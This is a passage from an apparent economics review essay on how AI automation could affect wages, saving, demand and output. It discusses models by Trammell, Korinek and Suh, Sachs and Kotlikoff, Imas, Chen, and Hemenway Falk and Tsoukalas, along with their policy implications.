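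The effect is stronger in Korinek and Suh's model, because scarce resources also make new machines less profitable. If 10 percent of income goes to a fixed resource such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years and labor loses its premium after 25, even under business as usual.

Trammell argues that without such a shortage, full automation need not lower wages at all. Even if machines can produce everything alone, people may still be a little more productive with machines around them. In one of his examples,

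$$Y = \left(\sqrt{K} + \sqrt{L}\right)^2$$

with technology held at one. If a single worker has 100 units of capital, the wage is 11 and the labor share is 9 percent. With 10,000 units the wage is 101, although the labor share is only 1 percent. Plentiful capital has made the worker rich while making her nearly irrelevant to total output.

If robots can replace people perfectly, the effect on wages depends on what a robot costs. Trammell describes an economy that divides its capital between robots and ordinary equipment, which both people and robots use. When equipment earns a third of income, the best division gives each worker, human or robot, equipment worth half the price of a robot. Capital worth 2.5 years of US output is about $440,000 per worker, so wages would rise if a robot cost more than about $875,000 and fall if it cost less. At Erdil and Besiroglu's figure of $15,000, which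 excludes the robot's body, wages would fall by about three quarters unless technology improved. These numbers are rough because much of the country's capital is housing.

Capital can also be plentiful but out of workers' reach. If technology improves faster for machines that work alone than for tools that people use, investors move their money to those machines, and wages can fall toward zero. Trammell considers this shift of capital an important reason for pessimism. *Wages under superintelligence* makes the similar but starker argument that an AI that gets more out of every machine than people do can outbid them for all the machines, leaving people with what they can produce with their bare hands.

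In Trammell and Korinek's account, wages rise or fall depending on returns to scale, the importance of natural resources and the direction of technical change.

### Rising GDP without a living wage

Restrepo accepts that scarce land weakens his guarantee, because people in a zone without AGI would have to compete with the AI economy for land. But he argues that wages and land rents together would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That is true of society as a whole, but tenants who own no land would receive none of the rent.

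The same problem arises with machines and computing power. In these models, most people can lose their livelihoods while GDP rises, so GDP alone would not reveal the loss. In Korinek and Suh's aggressive scenario, wages collapse within about three years while growth accelerates toward 18 percent a year, a rate at which output doubles about every four years.

Low wages don't have to mean poverty, because people could live on dividends, government support or charity, as Barnett points out. Trammell expects most income eventually to come from investments or redistribution. But the richest tenth of Americans own most of the country's wealth, so many others have little besides their wages to live on. Governments would also need a new source of money for support, because taxes on labor income can't function in Restrepo's long run, as Agrawal and colleagues note. Restrepo suggests treating computing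 power as a public resource and sharing the returns. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI might gain overwhelming political power, which could make such sharing harder.

The loss of wages doesn't reduce output in either model. Restrepo takes growth in computing power as given, so nobody has to save to pay for it. Korinek and Suh describe a single household that does all the work and owns all the machines. When its wages collapse, its income from machines more than makes up for the loss, so it can keep spending and investing. In a real economy, many people who lost their wages would own few machines, so they would save and spend less.

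## Output that shrinks because saving falls: Robots Are Us

If people who lose their wages stop saving and nobody saves in their place, an economy can end up with too little capital to benefit from its better machines. Sachs and Kotlikoff described in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (2012) how this could make every later generation poorer. *Robots Are Us* (Benzell et al., 2015), which they wrote with two co-authors, presents a model in which total output also ends up below where it began. Both results depend on owners of capital saving almost none of their profits.

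### How better machines can make later generations poorer

Sachs and Kotlikoff use an overlapping generations model, in which each person lives for two periods of roughly thirty years each. Young people do unskilled work, consume half their wages and invest the rest in machines and in their own skills. When they are old, they live on the income from both and leave nothing to their children. All the economy's capital therefore comes from the wages of the young.

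In their example, machines can replace young workers perfectly but need skilled older workers to run them. In one generation, machines unexpectedly become ten times as productive.

| | Before | First generation | Second generation | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of the young | 5.10 | 2.53 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Stock of machines | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Stock of skills | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
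| Output | 18.1 | 51.9 | 27.7 | 22.7 |

At first, output almost triples and the gains go to the old, who own the machines and the skills. The young compete with the machines, so their wage halves. They save half of this smaller wage, which leaves the next generation with less capital, and they put more of their savings into machines and less into skills. These changes lower the wage again.

Output still ends up 25 percent higher than before. The misery in the title refers to lifetime welfare, which falls by about 20 percent for everyone born after the first two generations. The figures imply that people consume 60 percent less when young and almost 60 percent more when old. The young can't borrow to even this out, because only the old have money to lend and they won't live long enough to be repaid.

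Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, give a simpler version in which output can fall. Robots produce goods on their own, while workers need ordinary machines. Savers invest in whichever pays more, so when robots improve, money moves out of ordinary machines until both earn the same return. Workers then have less equipment and earn less:

$$w = (1-\varepsilon)\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\Theta}\right)^{\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)}$$

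Here $w$ is the wage, $\Theta$ is the output of a unit of capital used as a robot, and $\varepsilon$ is the machines' share of income in human production. If that share is one third, doubling $\Theta$ cuts wages by 29 percent.

Suppose people save 30 percent of their wages, robots are just barely worth using, and savers know that robots are about to become twice as productive. The equations then give these results:

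| Before = 100 | First generation | Later generations |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | 71 | 71 |
| Capital | 100 | 71 |
| Output | 114 | 94 |

Output booms for one generation and then settles 6 percent below its starting point. Total consumption hardly changes in the long run, because a smaller stock of capital costs less to replace. With further progress, output returns to its original level once robots are four times as productive as they were at the start, and it rises from there.

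Later generations are worse off in this version if $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ exceeds the saving rate. When the share $\varepsilon$ is one third, that happens whenever people save less than half their wages. Sachs and colleagues then add a second good that robots can't make. In many of their simulations, small improvements in robots harm later generations, but very large ones start lasting growth because people can charge more and more for the work that robots can't do.

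### Software that competes with its authors

In *Robots Are Us*, the machines are software. Firms in the model sell everything they make, and the damage comes from a lack of saving. Martin Ford's argument is instead about lost consumers, though Benzell and colleagues' wording resembles it when they write that smart machines "undermine their customer base".

As Imas explains it, the economy in "Robots Are Us" produces one good, made from capital and code, and one personal service, which needs human workers. Everyone can provide the service, but only some people can also write code. The crisis begins when a new technology makes code last longer.

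This is good for coders at first. Their code keeps its value, so their pay rises, they save more, and the capital stock grows. Then old code piles up. If 70 percent of it survives from one generation to the next and people keep writing the same amount, the stock eventually reaches 3.3 times what a single generation writes. New code adds little to such a large stock, so coders' pay falls and many of them move into services, where they push down everyone else's pay. Lower wages reduce saving, which shrinks the capital stock. The economy ends up with more code than ever but too little capital to use with it.

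Imas reports a simulation in which people save 20 percent of their wages and the share of code that survives each generation rises from zero to 70 percent. National income first rises by 7.8 percent and then falls to 4.2 percent below its starting level. Capital falls by 65 percent, wages by 25 percent and long-run welfare by 16.5 percent. If people save 85 percent of their wages instead, welfare is permanently higher.

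The lower saving rate is much closer to reality. If a generation works for thirty years, wages are 60 percent of output, and workers save 20 percent of their wages, they build capital worth 3.6 years of output. The US figure used earlier was 2.5 years. If they saved 85 percent, they would build about 15 years' worth.

But income falls slowly, and by only 11 percent from its peak to its final level. Even if the whole decline took place within thirty years, the economy would shrink by only 0.4 percent a year. Ordinary technical progress of 1 percent a year would add about a third to output over the same period, so GDP would probably keep rising. This mechanism is therefore more likely to slow growth than to make output collapse.

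### Whether the owners of capital save

In all of these models, the old own the capital and consume everything it earns, so profits never pay for new machines. In Sachs and Kotlikoff's example, better machines raise the return on savings from about 5.6 to 10.6 percent a year, assuming a generation lasts thirty years. The old still save nothing, and the young still save half of their wage, because the model gives them preferences under which saving doesn't depend on the return.

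A household that plans over an infinite horizon would respond differently, because it receives profits as well as wages and can save out of both. When capital becomes scarce and its return rises, the household consumes less and builds more capital, which ends the shortage. Under full automation, extra machines don't lower the return, so this saving can sustain growth forever. Most of the growth models in the previous sections include such a household or fix the saving rate, so they can't produce this kind of decline.

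Gasteiger and Prettner (2020), in *Automation, Stagnation, and the Implications of a Robot Tax*, confirm that long-run growth depends on saving behavior. Robots that replace workers perfectly produce permanent growth in models with an infinitely lived household. In the paper's overlapping-generations model, growth stops because the robots hold down wages, and people invest in robots out of their wages.

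They find that the result still holds if people live through an extra period, leave bequests or care about their children's welfare, and that growth would require parents to value their children's welfare more than their own. But with the paper's numbers, robots are so unproductive that a dollar of savings returns only 53 cents after a generation of 25 years, because a robot costs almost twice as much as it earns before it wears out.

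The same equations give permanent growth if capital is productive enough. In the version with bequests, capital has to return more than about 4 percent a year, or more than 2 percent if parents value their children's welfare as much as their own. Only the version without bequests stagnates at every rate of return.

Sachs and Kotlikoff's result is just as fragile. If the old left a tenth of their income to their children, and the children saved half of it, as they do with their wages, capital would grow without limit after the improvement in machines.

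Actual owners of capital probably save more than that. Imas cites historical estimates that wealthy owners spend a smaller share of extra income than workers do, though the 20 cents per dollar in his example is an assumption. If wealthy owners receive most of the income from AI, a shortage of saving looks unlikely and a shortfall in demand becomes more plausible. Gasteiger and Prettner don't predict stagnation either. They say that which model describes saving better is an empirical question.

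The slow pace of the decline is another reason to doubt the pessimistic result. Imas points out that each period in *Robots Are Us* lasts 30 to 40 years, which gives pension funds and governments a long time to react. He also expects services that rely on human workers to grow and employ more of the people who lose their jobs. But a slow decline might not prompt much reaction, because output rises at first in these models, the people who gain are already established, and many of those who lose are too young to vote or not yet born.

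### Saving on behalf of the young

Because better machines increase what the economy can produce, a government can in principle make every generation better off. Sachs and Kotlikoff propose a one-time levy on the old when they receive their windfall. In their example, the government takes about a fifth of the old's machines, keeps that amount invested permanently and pays the income to each new generation of young workers. The young can then save much more than their wages alone would allow.

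Everyone ends up better off than before the machines improved, including the generation that pays the levy. The levy raises output more than the published table shows, because the table repeats the output figures from the case without a levy. With the stocks of machines and skills listed in the table, long-run output would be about 80 instead of 22.7.

Sachs and colleagues propose a recurring tax on retirees' capital income. In one simulation, a rate of about 70 percent pays for grants that fully replace the wages young people lose. The tax doesn't discourage saving in the model, because people save the same share of their income whatever return they expect. Real savers might save less or move their money abroad.

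Benzell and colleagues also find that redistribution can prevent the decline, but only if it is carefully tailored to people's skills and generation. They warn that less targeted measures, such as requiring technology to be open source, can make matters worse.

In Gasteiger and Prettner's model, a tax on robots encourages investment in ordinary machines, which raises wages and saving, but it increases output by at most about 0.1 percent. That simulation has only about three robots for every 10,000 workers, so there is almost nothing to tax. The result is therefore weak evidence about an economy in which robots do most of the work.

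Imas notes that redistribution here is meant to get money to people who will save and invest it, whereas a demand shortfall calls for giving money to people who will spend it. He favors spreading ownership of capital widely, which could do both.

### Lost experience instead of lost capital

Later economists have taken up the idea, but it remains marginal in the literature on AI and growth. Gasteiger and Prettner's paper had 191 citations on Google Scholar by September 2026. Trammell and Korinek mention falling saving only briefly in their review of growth models.

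The newest successor is *Immiserizing Automation*, by Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), who name the papers by Sachs, Kotlikoff and Benzell as the closest to their own. In their model, the economy runs short of experienced workers rather than capital, because people have to do junior work before they can do senior work, and machines replace only the juniors.

Suppose a junior earns 33 and a senior 67, and a machine can do the junior's work for 10 percent less. Competition cuts junior pay to 30, while cheaper assistance raises senior pay to about 70. Total career pay is almost unchanged, but more of it comes late. If people value a dollar of senior pay at only 50 cents when they choose a career, this one becomes about 2 percent less attractive. Some people then choose work that needs no experience, where they produce less over their lifetimes.

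Output rises at first because the economy still has the senior workers it trained earlier. Once they retire, output falls below its original level if the machines are only slightly cheaper than the juniors they replaced. If the machines are much cheaper, the direct savings outweigh the loss of experience and output rises permanently. Cheap, capable AI would therefore be less likely to reduce output in this way than a mediocre system that companies adopt to save a few percent.

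The result doesn't depend on a failure to save or any market failure. Asriyan and colleagues show that any policy to prevent the decline would hurt someone, such as the senior workers who gain from higher pay without having accepted lower pay as juniors.

They also tested the idea on industrial robots in the United States. Industries in which robots mainly took over junior tasks lost more jobs than others, their workforces aged more, and the pay gap between younger and older workers widened. For realistic cost savings, the model implies that robots raised total output if output includes the value of what people do outside paid work. But so many people left the labor force that the gain in GDP almost disappeared.

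## Output that shrinks because spending falls: Imas's model

Too much saving can also shrink an economy if nobody borrows the money and spends it. Imas modeled this case because the papers behind the main growth forecasts, which rely on tools such as Hulten's theorem, leave it out. A few economists had already studied related problems. Gries and Naudé (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, Jobs, Inequality and Productivity*, added limits on demand to a growth model that includes AI. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, build on their 2021 argument that automation could cause unemployment by weakening demand.

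### From an island to an equation

Imas starts with a parable that Tom Cunningham suggested to him. An island has 100 workers and 10 owners, who live on fish and coconuts. The workers use the owners' nets and ladders and spend all their wages. Each owner wants at most ten fish and ten coconuts a day. When someone invents nets that fish by themselves, the workers move to the coconut groves, fish gets cheaper and output rises. Then someone invents a coconut harvester. The workers have no other jobs to move to, so they earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines could supply 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200.

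The workers still want to eat and still know how to fish, and the owners no longer need the old nets, so the workers could rent them cheaply and feed each other. Output stays at 200 only if something prevents this, such as the owners keeping everyone off the beach. Restrepo's argument that workers could move to a zone without AGI also relies on workers being able to produce for each other. The argument is less convincing for a modern economy, where laid-off accountants can't easily supply each other with food and housing.

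The model replaces the island with the two groups from the first section's toy economy, workers who spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners who spend 20. In place of investment, there is some baseline spending, $B$, that doesn't depend on current income. Firms produce exactly what people buy. If $s$ is the labor share, output is

$$Y = B + \left[0.9s + 0.2(1-s)\right]Y \quad\Rightarrow\quad Y = \frac{B}{0.8 - 0.7s}$$

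With baseline spending of 38 and a labor share of 60 percent, output is 38 divided by 0.38, or 100.

Imas then supposes that AI cuts the labor share to 5 percent and lowers prices by 30 percent. People already have most of what they want, so baseline spending rises only to 40. Output is now 40 divided by 0.765, or about 52, so it has almost halved even though the economy could produce far more than before.

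Even an output of 52 may be too high. Workers now earn 2.6 and owners 49.7, and together they spend about 12 out of that income. The other 40 of spending needed to support that output has to come from past savings or loans. If the workers borrowed all of it, their debts would grow by about fifteen times their income each year, and no lender would allow that for long.

### How far the labor share must fall

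If baseline spending grows by a factor $g$, output falls below 100 when

$$s < \frac{0.8 - 0.38g}{0.7}$$

| Growth factor of baseline spending | Output falls if the labor share is below | Output at a labor share of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 60% | 50 |
| 1.05 | 57% | 52 |
| 1.25 | 46% | 62 |
| 1.43 | 37% | 71 |
| 1.75 | 19% | 87 |
| 2.00 | 6% | 99 |

Above a factor of about 2.1, output rises however little workers earn.

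Imas finds this relationship reassuring because the labor share may have to fall a long way before output does, but this holds only if people buy much more when goods get cheaper. In his example, baseline spending grows by just 5 percent, so output starts to fall once the labor share drops from 60 to 57 percent. The factor of 1.43 corresponds to people spending the same amount of money after prices fall by 30 percent, and so getting 43 percent more goods. Although these people show no sign of having all the goods they want, output still falls by 29 percent when the labor share reaches 5 percent.

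The result changes little if owners spend somewhat more than the assumed 20 cents per dollar. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, cites estimates of 30 to 40 cents for income from capital. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) puts the extra consumption from each dollar of AI-related wealth gains at about 1.6 cents. If an extra dollar of annual profit raises share values by $20, consumption rises by 32 cents per dollar of profit. If owners spend 35 cents, and baseline spending is reset so that output still starts at 100, output falls to 54 instead of 52.

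The fall in the US labor share partly tests this model. Liberty Street Economics' *The R\*–Labor Share Nexus* (2026), by Sophia Cho and John Williams of the New York Fed, reports that the labor share in most private business stayed between 60 and 65 percent from 1970 to 2000 and is now about 55 percent. In Imas's equation, a drop from 60 to 55 percent cuts output by 8 percent unless baseline spending grows. Output grew over that period, so other spending must have made up the difference. The most obvious candidate is investment, which the simple equation leaves out.

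### Where the owners' savings go

A second version of Imas's model includes investment. Before AI, output is 100 units and firms invest 15 of them, which implies baseline spending of about 23. After the labor share falls to 5 percent, households would buy only about 46 of the 100 units, so investment would have to rise above 50 to keep output at 100. Imas considers that unrealistic unless AI creates many more profitable projects.

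In his example output instead drops to about 37. That figure fits an economy in which firms keep investing 15 percent of whatever they sell:

$$Y = \frac{23}{0.765 - 0.15} \approx 37$$

If firms kept investing the original 15 units, output would settle near 50. It falls further because firms replace less of their equipment when sales are weak.

As in the toy economy, the owners' extra saving lowers the natural rate of interest, and output shrinks if the natural rate falls below the lowest rate the central bank can set. Economists call a long period of this secular stagnation. Cho and Williams put the US natural rate at about 1 percent after inflation. With expected inflation of 2 percent, a policy rate of zero is a real rate of minus 2 percent, so the natural rate could fall by about three percentage points before the Federal Reserve ran out of ordinary rate cuts.

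Imas's claim that lower interest rates don't help in this situation, because borrowing costs aren't the problem, is true only once rates have reached their floor. Fornaro and Wolf show how much difference monetary policy can make before then. In their example, AI raises capital's share of income from 40 to 43 percent and would raise output by 10 percent at full employment. If the central bank keeps the real interest rate unchanged, output falls by 7 percent. If it aims for full employment, output rises by the full 10 percent, though workers consume less at first.

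In the model, the natural rate rises before it falls, because companies borrow heavily to buy the new machines. Something like this first phase may already have happened. Wray (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, attributes 40 percent of US growth in the first half of 2025 to the AI boom. Once the machines are in place, investment slows and weaker spending by workers pulls the natural rate below its starting point. In one simulation it hits the lower bound and the economy gets stuck. But that simulation starts with a real bond rate of only 0.5 percent and a floor of zero, so the central bank has very little room to cut rates.

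In the early phase, firms need fewer workers for the tasks they still do by hand, so real wages have to fall if everyone is to stay employed. Because employers rarely cut pay in dollars, prices have to rise instead. A central bank that wants to prevent this inflation has to accept higher unemployment, even as AI makes the economy more productive.

In Imas's extreme case, investment would have to absorb more than half of a $28 trillion economy, or about $15 trillion a year. By comparison, Wray cites estimates that data centers worldwide will need a total of $5 trillion to $7 trillion over the five years from 2026 to 2030.

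But an economy that could run with a labor share of 5 percent would have many more uses for capital. In the growth models described earlier, extra machines never run short of workers under full automation. Such an economy would grow by almost 13 percent a year if it invested 53 percent of output, given Imas's ratio of capital to output and the 5 percent depreciation that ratio implies. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, full automation would hold the return on capital at about 9 percent, compared with 5.5 percent at the start. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Imas and Trammell in 2026, thinks it would be crazy for people to have AGI and not want to build more data centers to run it.

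A lack of profitable investments therefore seems more likely if AI replaces many workers but still depends on others, because wages then fall relative to other income while additional machines bring diminishing returns.

### Lending instead of wages

Owners can also lend their savings to people who want to consume. In *Indebted Demand* (2021), the economists Atif Mian, Ludwig Straub and Amir Sufi explain why this raises spending at first and lowers it later. Suppose an owner lends a worker $100 at 5 percent interest. The worker spends the money, which raises demand by $100. From then on, the worker pays the owner $5 a year in interest. The worker would have spent $4.50 of that, and the owner spends $1, so total spending is $3.50 a year lower for as long as the loan lasts.

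Keeping demand up then requires more loans, and lower interest rates to make them affordable. Mian and colleagues find that rising inequality and looser financial rules have increased household debt in this way and lowered the natural rate of interest. When debt is high enough, interest rates end up at their lower bound, in what they call a debt trap. Rate cuts lead to a boom but weaken demand later, and in a 2020 version of the paper Mian and colleagues say the same of government deficits. They see redistribution as one of the few ways out. Most macroeconomic models miss this problem. Mian, Straub and Sufi (2023) point out in *Inequality in Finance and Macroeconomics* that a lasting shift of income toward the rich has no effect on the main totals in those models.

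American data loosely fit the theory. Cho and Williams find that the natural rate fell from 2.5 to 4 percent before 2000 to about 1 percent now, and that the labor share fell with it. A one-point drop in the natural rate accompanies a drop of about 2.5 points in the labor share. If that pattern continued, a fall in the labor share from 55 to 45 percent would accompany a drop of more than four points in the natural rate, which is more than the Federal Reserve could match with ordinary rate cuts.

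This is a weak basis for a forecast about AI. Cho and Williams suggest that slower growth and longer lives may have reduced both the labor share and the natural rate. They don't claim that a falling labor share lowers the natural rate, and they expect faster growth to raise both. AI would probably combine faster growth with a lower labor share, and their data contain few examples of that combination.

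### Whether rich people run out of things to buy

Satiation means having so much of something that a lower price no longer makes you buy more. Imas borrows an example from the economist Luis Garicano. The real price of artificial light fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, but people didn't use 40,000 times as much, because at some point every room is bright enough.

The example shows satiation in one product. A family that spends less on lamps can spend more on travel, and Imas lists air conditioning, cosmetic surgery and video games as things that earlier generations never thought to want. In the interview with Patel, Trammell imagines that a Mongolian of the distant past, trying to predict the effects of automation, might have expected people to get their fill of horses, yogurt and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented other things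 to buy, and singers still receive a tiny share of total spending.

In the same interview, Imas says that growth turns negative only if there is a hard limit on what rich people want to buy and they also don't invest the money they have left. He calls these conditions improbable. Trammell had already told him so after reading the essay, and Imas replied that this was the essay's point.

Very rich people seem to reach something like a limit on consumption. Patel mentions Mark Zuckerberg, who could have Meta pay him dividends and spend them but prefers to let the company build data centers. That reduces demand for consumer goods and increases demand for chips, buildings and electricity, so output doesn't fall. Saving by people like him becomes a problem only if companies run out of projects worth investing in.

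Satiation is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a slump. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, capitalists never reach a limit on consumption, but they enjoy owning wealth and save a larger share of their income as they get richer. The economy still has a slump if the central bank sets the interest rate too high.

New products are also a better answer to stagnation over decades than to a recession. In the version without investment, when the labor share is 5 percent, baseline spending has to double to keep output at 100. Spending could double over a generation, as it has before, but workers who lose their pay cut their spending within months, and new industries take years to grow.

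### What governments could do

Imas expects governments to act before output falls. His model leaves out any such response, but it can be used to estimate how large one would have to be. At a labor share of 5 percent, with no investment, private spending falls 36.5 units short of the amount needed to buy 100 units of output. Each dollar that the government taxes from owners and gives to workers raises spending by 70 cents, so closing the gap would require transferring about 52 percent of GDP. If the government borrowed the owners' savings instead of taxing owners, about 41 percent would be enough, because the loan wouldn't reduce what owners spend. No government could easily set up a program of that size in a year or two.

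A smaller shock would be much easier to manage. If the labor share fell to 45 percent, offsetting the lost spending would take taxes and transfers of about 12 percent of GDP, or borrowing of about 9 percent. The US federal deficit reached about 15 percent of GDP in 2020, so the government has borrowed on that scale before. These calculations leave out any rise in investment, which would reduce the amount needed.

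The speed of job losses affects whether governments respond. Imas thinks a quick rise in unemployment of two or three percentage points would count as a national emergency, and he cites the fast response to the pandemic. He worries more about a slow decline in which people keep finding work at lower pay. American telephone operators lost their jobs to automatic switching over about twenty years, and many ended up in worse-paid work, but this didn't cause a crisis. Governments are most likely to do nothing about a slow decline like this, but it also gives investment and new industries more time to grow.

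Of the specific policies, Fornaro and Wolf's employment subsidy helps the central bank most. The government taxes owners and uses the money to pay part of each firm's wage bill. This raises workers' spending and lowers firms' costs, which limits inflation. In their example, a 5 percent subsidy would return the labor share to 60 percent. They warn that the subsidy reduces investment if the economy is already at full employment.

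Imas prefers a public investment fund that pays dividends to every citizen, like Alaska's Permanent Fund. He would not let people sell their stakes, because someone who sold in an emergency could end up with no income from work or capital. In the interview he acknowledges that such a fund would do little for people who lose their jobs within six months. A negative income tax, which pays people whose earnings fall below a set level, would protect them from the day it took effect.

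### Chen's stress test

Chen, who works in New York University's electrical engineering department, published a more elaborate model in March 2026. It adds a feedback loop in which firms respond to disappointing sales by automating more to protect their profits, which reduces wages and sales again. New tasks for people counteract this. The model also covers lending and companies that act as middlemen. Chen uses the term "Ghost GDP", as Citrini did, and calls the model a stress test, not a forecast.

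The main result is a threshold for the growth rate of AI capability, above which the labor share collapses to zero unless governments step in. Leaving out new tasks, it is

$$g^* = \frac{1-\beta c}{\beta c}\,f'$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the feedback from weak sales to automation, $c$ is workers' propensity to consume, and $f'$ measures how strongly AI progress replaces labor. Chen sets $\beta$ at 0.30, $c$ at 0.85 and $f'$ at 0.15, which gives a threshold of about 44 percent a year. New tasks raise the threshold further.

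Chen simulates growth rates of 5, 20 and 40 percent. All three are below the threshold, so by the formula the labor share should settle at a new, lower level. Yet Chen describes the 40 percent case as an example of the explosive regime, and reports that without a policy response the labor share falls toward zero even at 20 percent. The proof is also inconsistent with the threshold formula, because stronger feedback from weak sales makes the economy more stable in the proof's stability condition but makes a collapse easier in the formula. The paper therefore doesn't establish how fast AI would have to improve to cause a spiral.

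The feedback also depends on firms overestimating demand, because in Chen's equations they speed up automation when demand is lower than they expected. Once they learn to expect weak sales, that pressure disappears, so the spiral can continue indefinitely only if they are too optimistic year after year.

It is also hard to say which growth rate describes real AI. Chen bases the range of rates on METR's estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete, but the rate in the model is how fast AI's output on a given task grows.

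Some of the model's other inputs also make a crisis more likely. Owners spend only 15 cents of each dollar, because the equations require the shares spent by the two groups to add up to one. Chen acknowledges that this is below the usual estimates and that it strengthens the feedback. In 2,000 simulations with randomly chosen inputs, the typical outcome was harmless, but about 14 percent produced a demand shortfall of more than 30 percent. Chen compares this with the chance of a major financial crisis in a given decade. But the 14 percent depends on the ranges used for the inputs, so it isn't an estimate of how likely a crisis is.

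Chen's wage data are weak evidence for the mechanism. Across 22 broad groups of occupations, each additional unit on a scale of AI exposure was associated with 6.5 percentage points less wage growth between 2019 and 2023. But ChatGPT came out only in late 2022, and the gap was already 3.9 points between 2015 and 2019. The remaining 2.7 points could easily be chance in a sample this small. Employment showed no clear relationship with exposure.

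Even taken at face value, the simulations don't predict a collapse in output. In the 20 percent case, consumption falls by 5 to 12 percent over ten years, compared with 5 percent in the recession of 2007 to 2009. Chen describes the effect on GDP as ambiguous because productivity rises at the same time.

The paper is more useful as a list of things to watch. Chen would largely give up the scenario if, by 2028, wages in exposed occupations had kept pace with the average, new kinds of work had appeared as fast as in earlier waves of automation, falling prices had raised the typical household's real income, and defaults had not risen in the private credit and mortgage markets most exposed to AI.

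## Firms that automate past their common interest: The AI Layoff Trap

In Chen's model, firms keep automating because they keep overestimating their sales. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (March 2026), Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that firms would automate too much even if they foresaw the damage. A firm keeps all the savings from replacing a worker, but the worker's lost spending hurts every firm that sold to her. Each firm therefore automates more than is best for firms as a group. Economists call the harm to other firms a demand externality. In the basic version of the model, prices and profits fall but production stays the same, so output doesn't collapse.

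### How each firm decides

Suppose an industry has five identical firms. At first, people do all the tasks for a wage of 1 per task. AI can do each task for 0.3, so automating a task saves the firm $s = 0.7$.

The worker who loses the task used to spend half her wage on the industry's products. She recovers 30 percent of her lost pay through a worse job or government benefits. Her income therefore falls by 0.7, and the industry loses sales of

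$$\ell = \lambda(1-\eta)w = 0.5 \times 0.7 \times 1 = 0.35$$

Here $w$ is the wage, $\lambda$ is the share of income that workers spend in the industry and $\eta$ is the share of lost pay that they recover. All the firms sell the same product at the same price, so they split the lost sales equally. The firm that automated the task loses 0.07, and its four rivals together lose the other 0.28.

Automation also gets harder as a firm extends it to less suitable tasks. The number $k$ measures how quickly this adjustment cost rises. If a firm with $L$ tasks automates a share $a_i$ of them, and the average share across all $N$ firms is $\bar a$, its profit is

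$$\pi_i = \pi_0 + L\left(s\,a_i - \ell\,\bar a - \frac{k}{2}a_i^2\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is its profit without any automation. One firm controls only a fraction $1/N$ of the average, so one more automated task adds $s - \ell/N - k a_i$ to its profit. It stops when this reaches zero. If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss $\ell$. With $k = 1$, the two choices are

$$a_{\text{firm}} = \frac{s-\ell/N}{k} = 0.63, \qquad a_{\text{joint}} = \frac{s-\ell}{k} = 0.35$$

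The gap between them is $\ell(1-1/N)/k$, or 28 percentage points. With very many firms, each ignores almost all the lost demand and automates 70 percent of its tasks.

To see the effect on profits, suppose each firm has 100 tasks, and customers from outside the industry spend 70 on its products.

| Share of tasks automated | Sales per firm | Costs | Profit | Workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
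| None | 120.0 | 100.0 | 20.0 | 100.0 |
| 35% (best for all firms together) | 107.8 | 81.6 | 26.1 | 75.5 |
| 63% (five firms) | 98.0 | 75.7 | 22.2 | 55.9 |
| 70% (very many firms) | 95.5 | 75.5 | 20.0 | 51.0 |

Workers' income includes what people recover after losing their jobs. Owners gain from some automation, but beyond 35 percent automation their profit falls while workers keep losing income. With very many firms, the owners' entire gain disappears. Workers would always prefer no automation, and so would a government that valued their income even half as much as profit.

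The conflict is starkest when AI saves little and is easy to install. If it costs 0.8 per task and there is no adjustment cost, each firm automates either everything or nothing. Its profit is then:

| | The other four hold back | The other four automate |
|---|---|---|
| This firm holds back | 20 | −8 |
| This firm automates | 33 | 5 |

Automating earns the firm 13 more whatever the others do, so all five do it and end up with 5 instead of 20. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone's best individual choice leaves them all worse off.

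### More competitors and better AI

More competition makes the problem worse, because each firm then bears a smaller share of the lost demand it causes. In the main example, a monopolist automates 35 percent, two competing firms automate 52.5 percent each, and five automate 63 percent each. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore expect the most damage in fragmented industries such as customer support, where thousands of firms are replacing staff at once, and less among dominant technology companies.

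Cheaper AI increases the saving $s$, which raises the actual rate of automation and the rate that is best for the firms jointly by the same amount, so the gap between them stays the same. AI that produces more per task widens the gap, because a firm that automates can also take customers from its rivals.

If AI produces 25 percent more per task than a person, the five firms automate about 78 percent of their tasks. Since they all expand equally, none gains market share. Each produces about 20 percent more than it did without AI, but its profit falls to 16.7. The best automation rate for the firms as a group is still 35 percent, because total spending in the model depends on people's incomes and doesn't rise when firms produce more.

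### Why only a tax on automation works in the model

A tax of 0.28 per automated task would make each firm pay for the sales it takes from the other four, and all five would then automate 35 percent of their tasks. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax. If the government keeps the revenue, each firm's profit falls to 16.3, which is less than it earns without the tax. If the government divides the revenue equally among the firms, each earns 26.1. It could also spend the money on retraining, which would help workers recover more of their lost pay and so reduce the tax needed later.

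The other policies don't close the gap:

- **Basic income.** Everyone receives the same payment with or without a job, so a layoff still cuts a worker's income by the same amount. The payments raise sales but don't change a firm's gain from automating one more task.
- **Taxes on profits.** A 30 percent tax takes 30 percent of profit at every level of automation. The most profitable level is still 63 percent.
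- **Shares for workers.** Workers spend part of the profits they receive in the industry, but most of that money goes to rival firms. Even if workers received all the profits, firms would automate 58 percent.
- **Agreements between firms.** If four of the five cooperate, they automate 42 percent each and earn 24.4. The fifth automates 63 percent and earns 28.1, so every member has a reason to leave.

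Retraining and severance pay help to the extent that they replace lost income. If laid-off workers recovered 60 percent of their pay instead of 30, the gap would shrink from 28 to 16 points, and if they recovered all of it, the gap would vanish. If they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, because their rivals would receive most of the extra spending.

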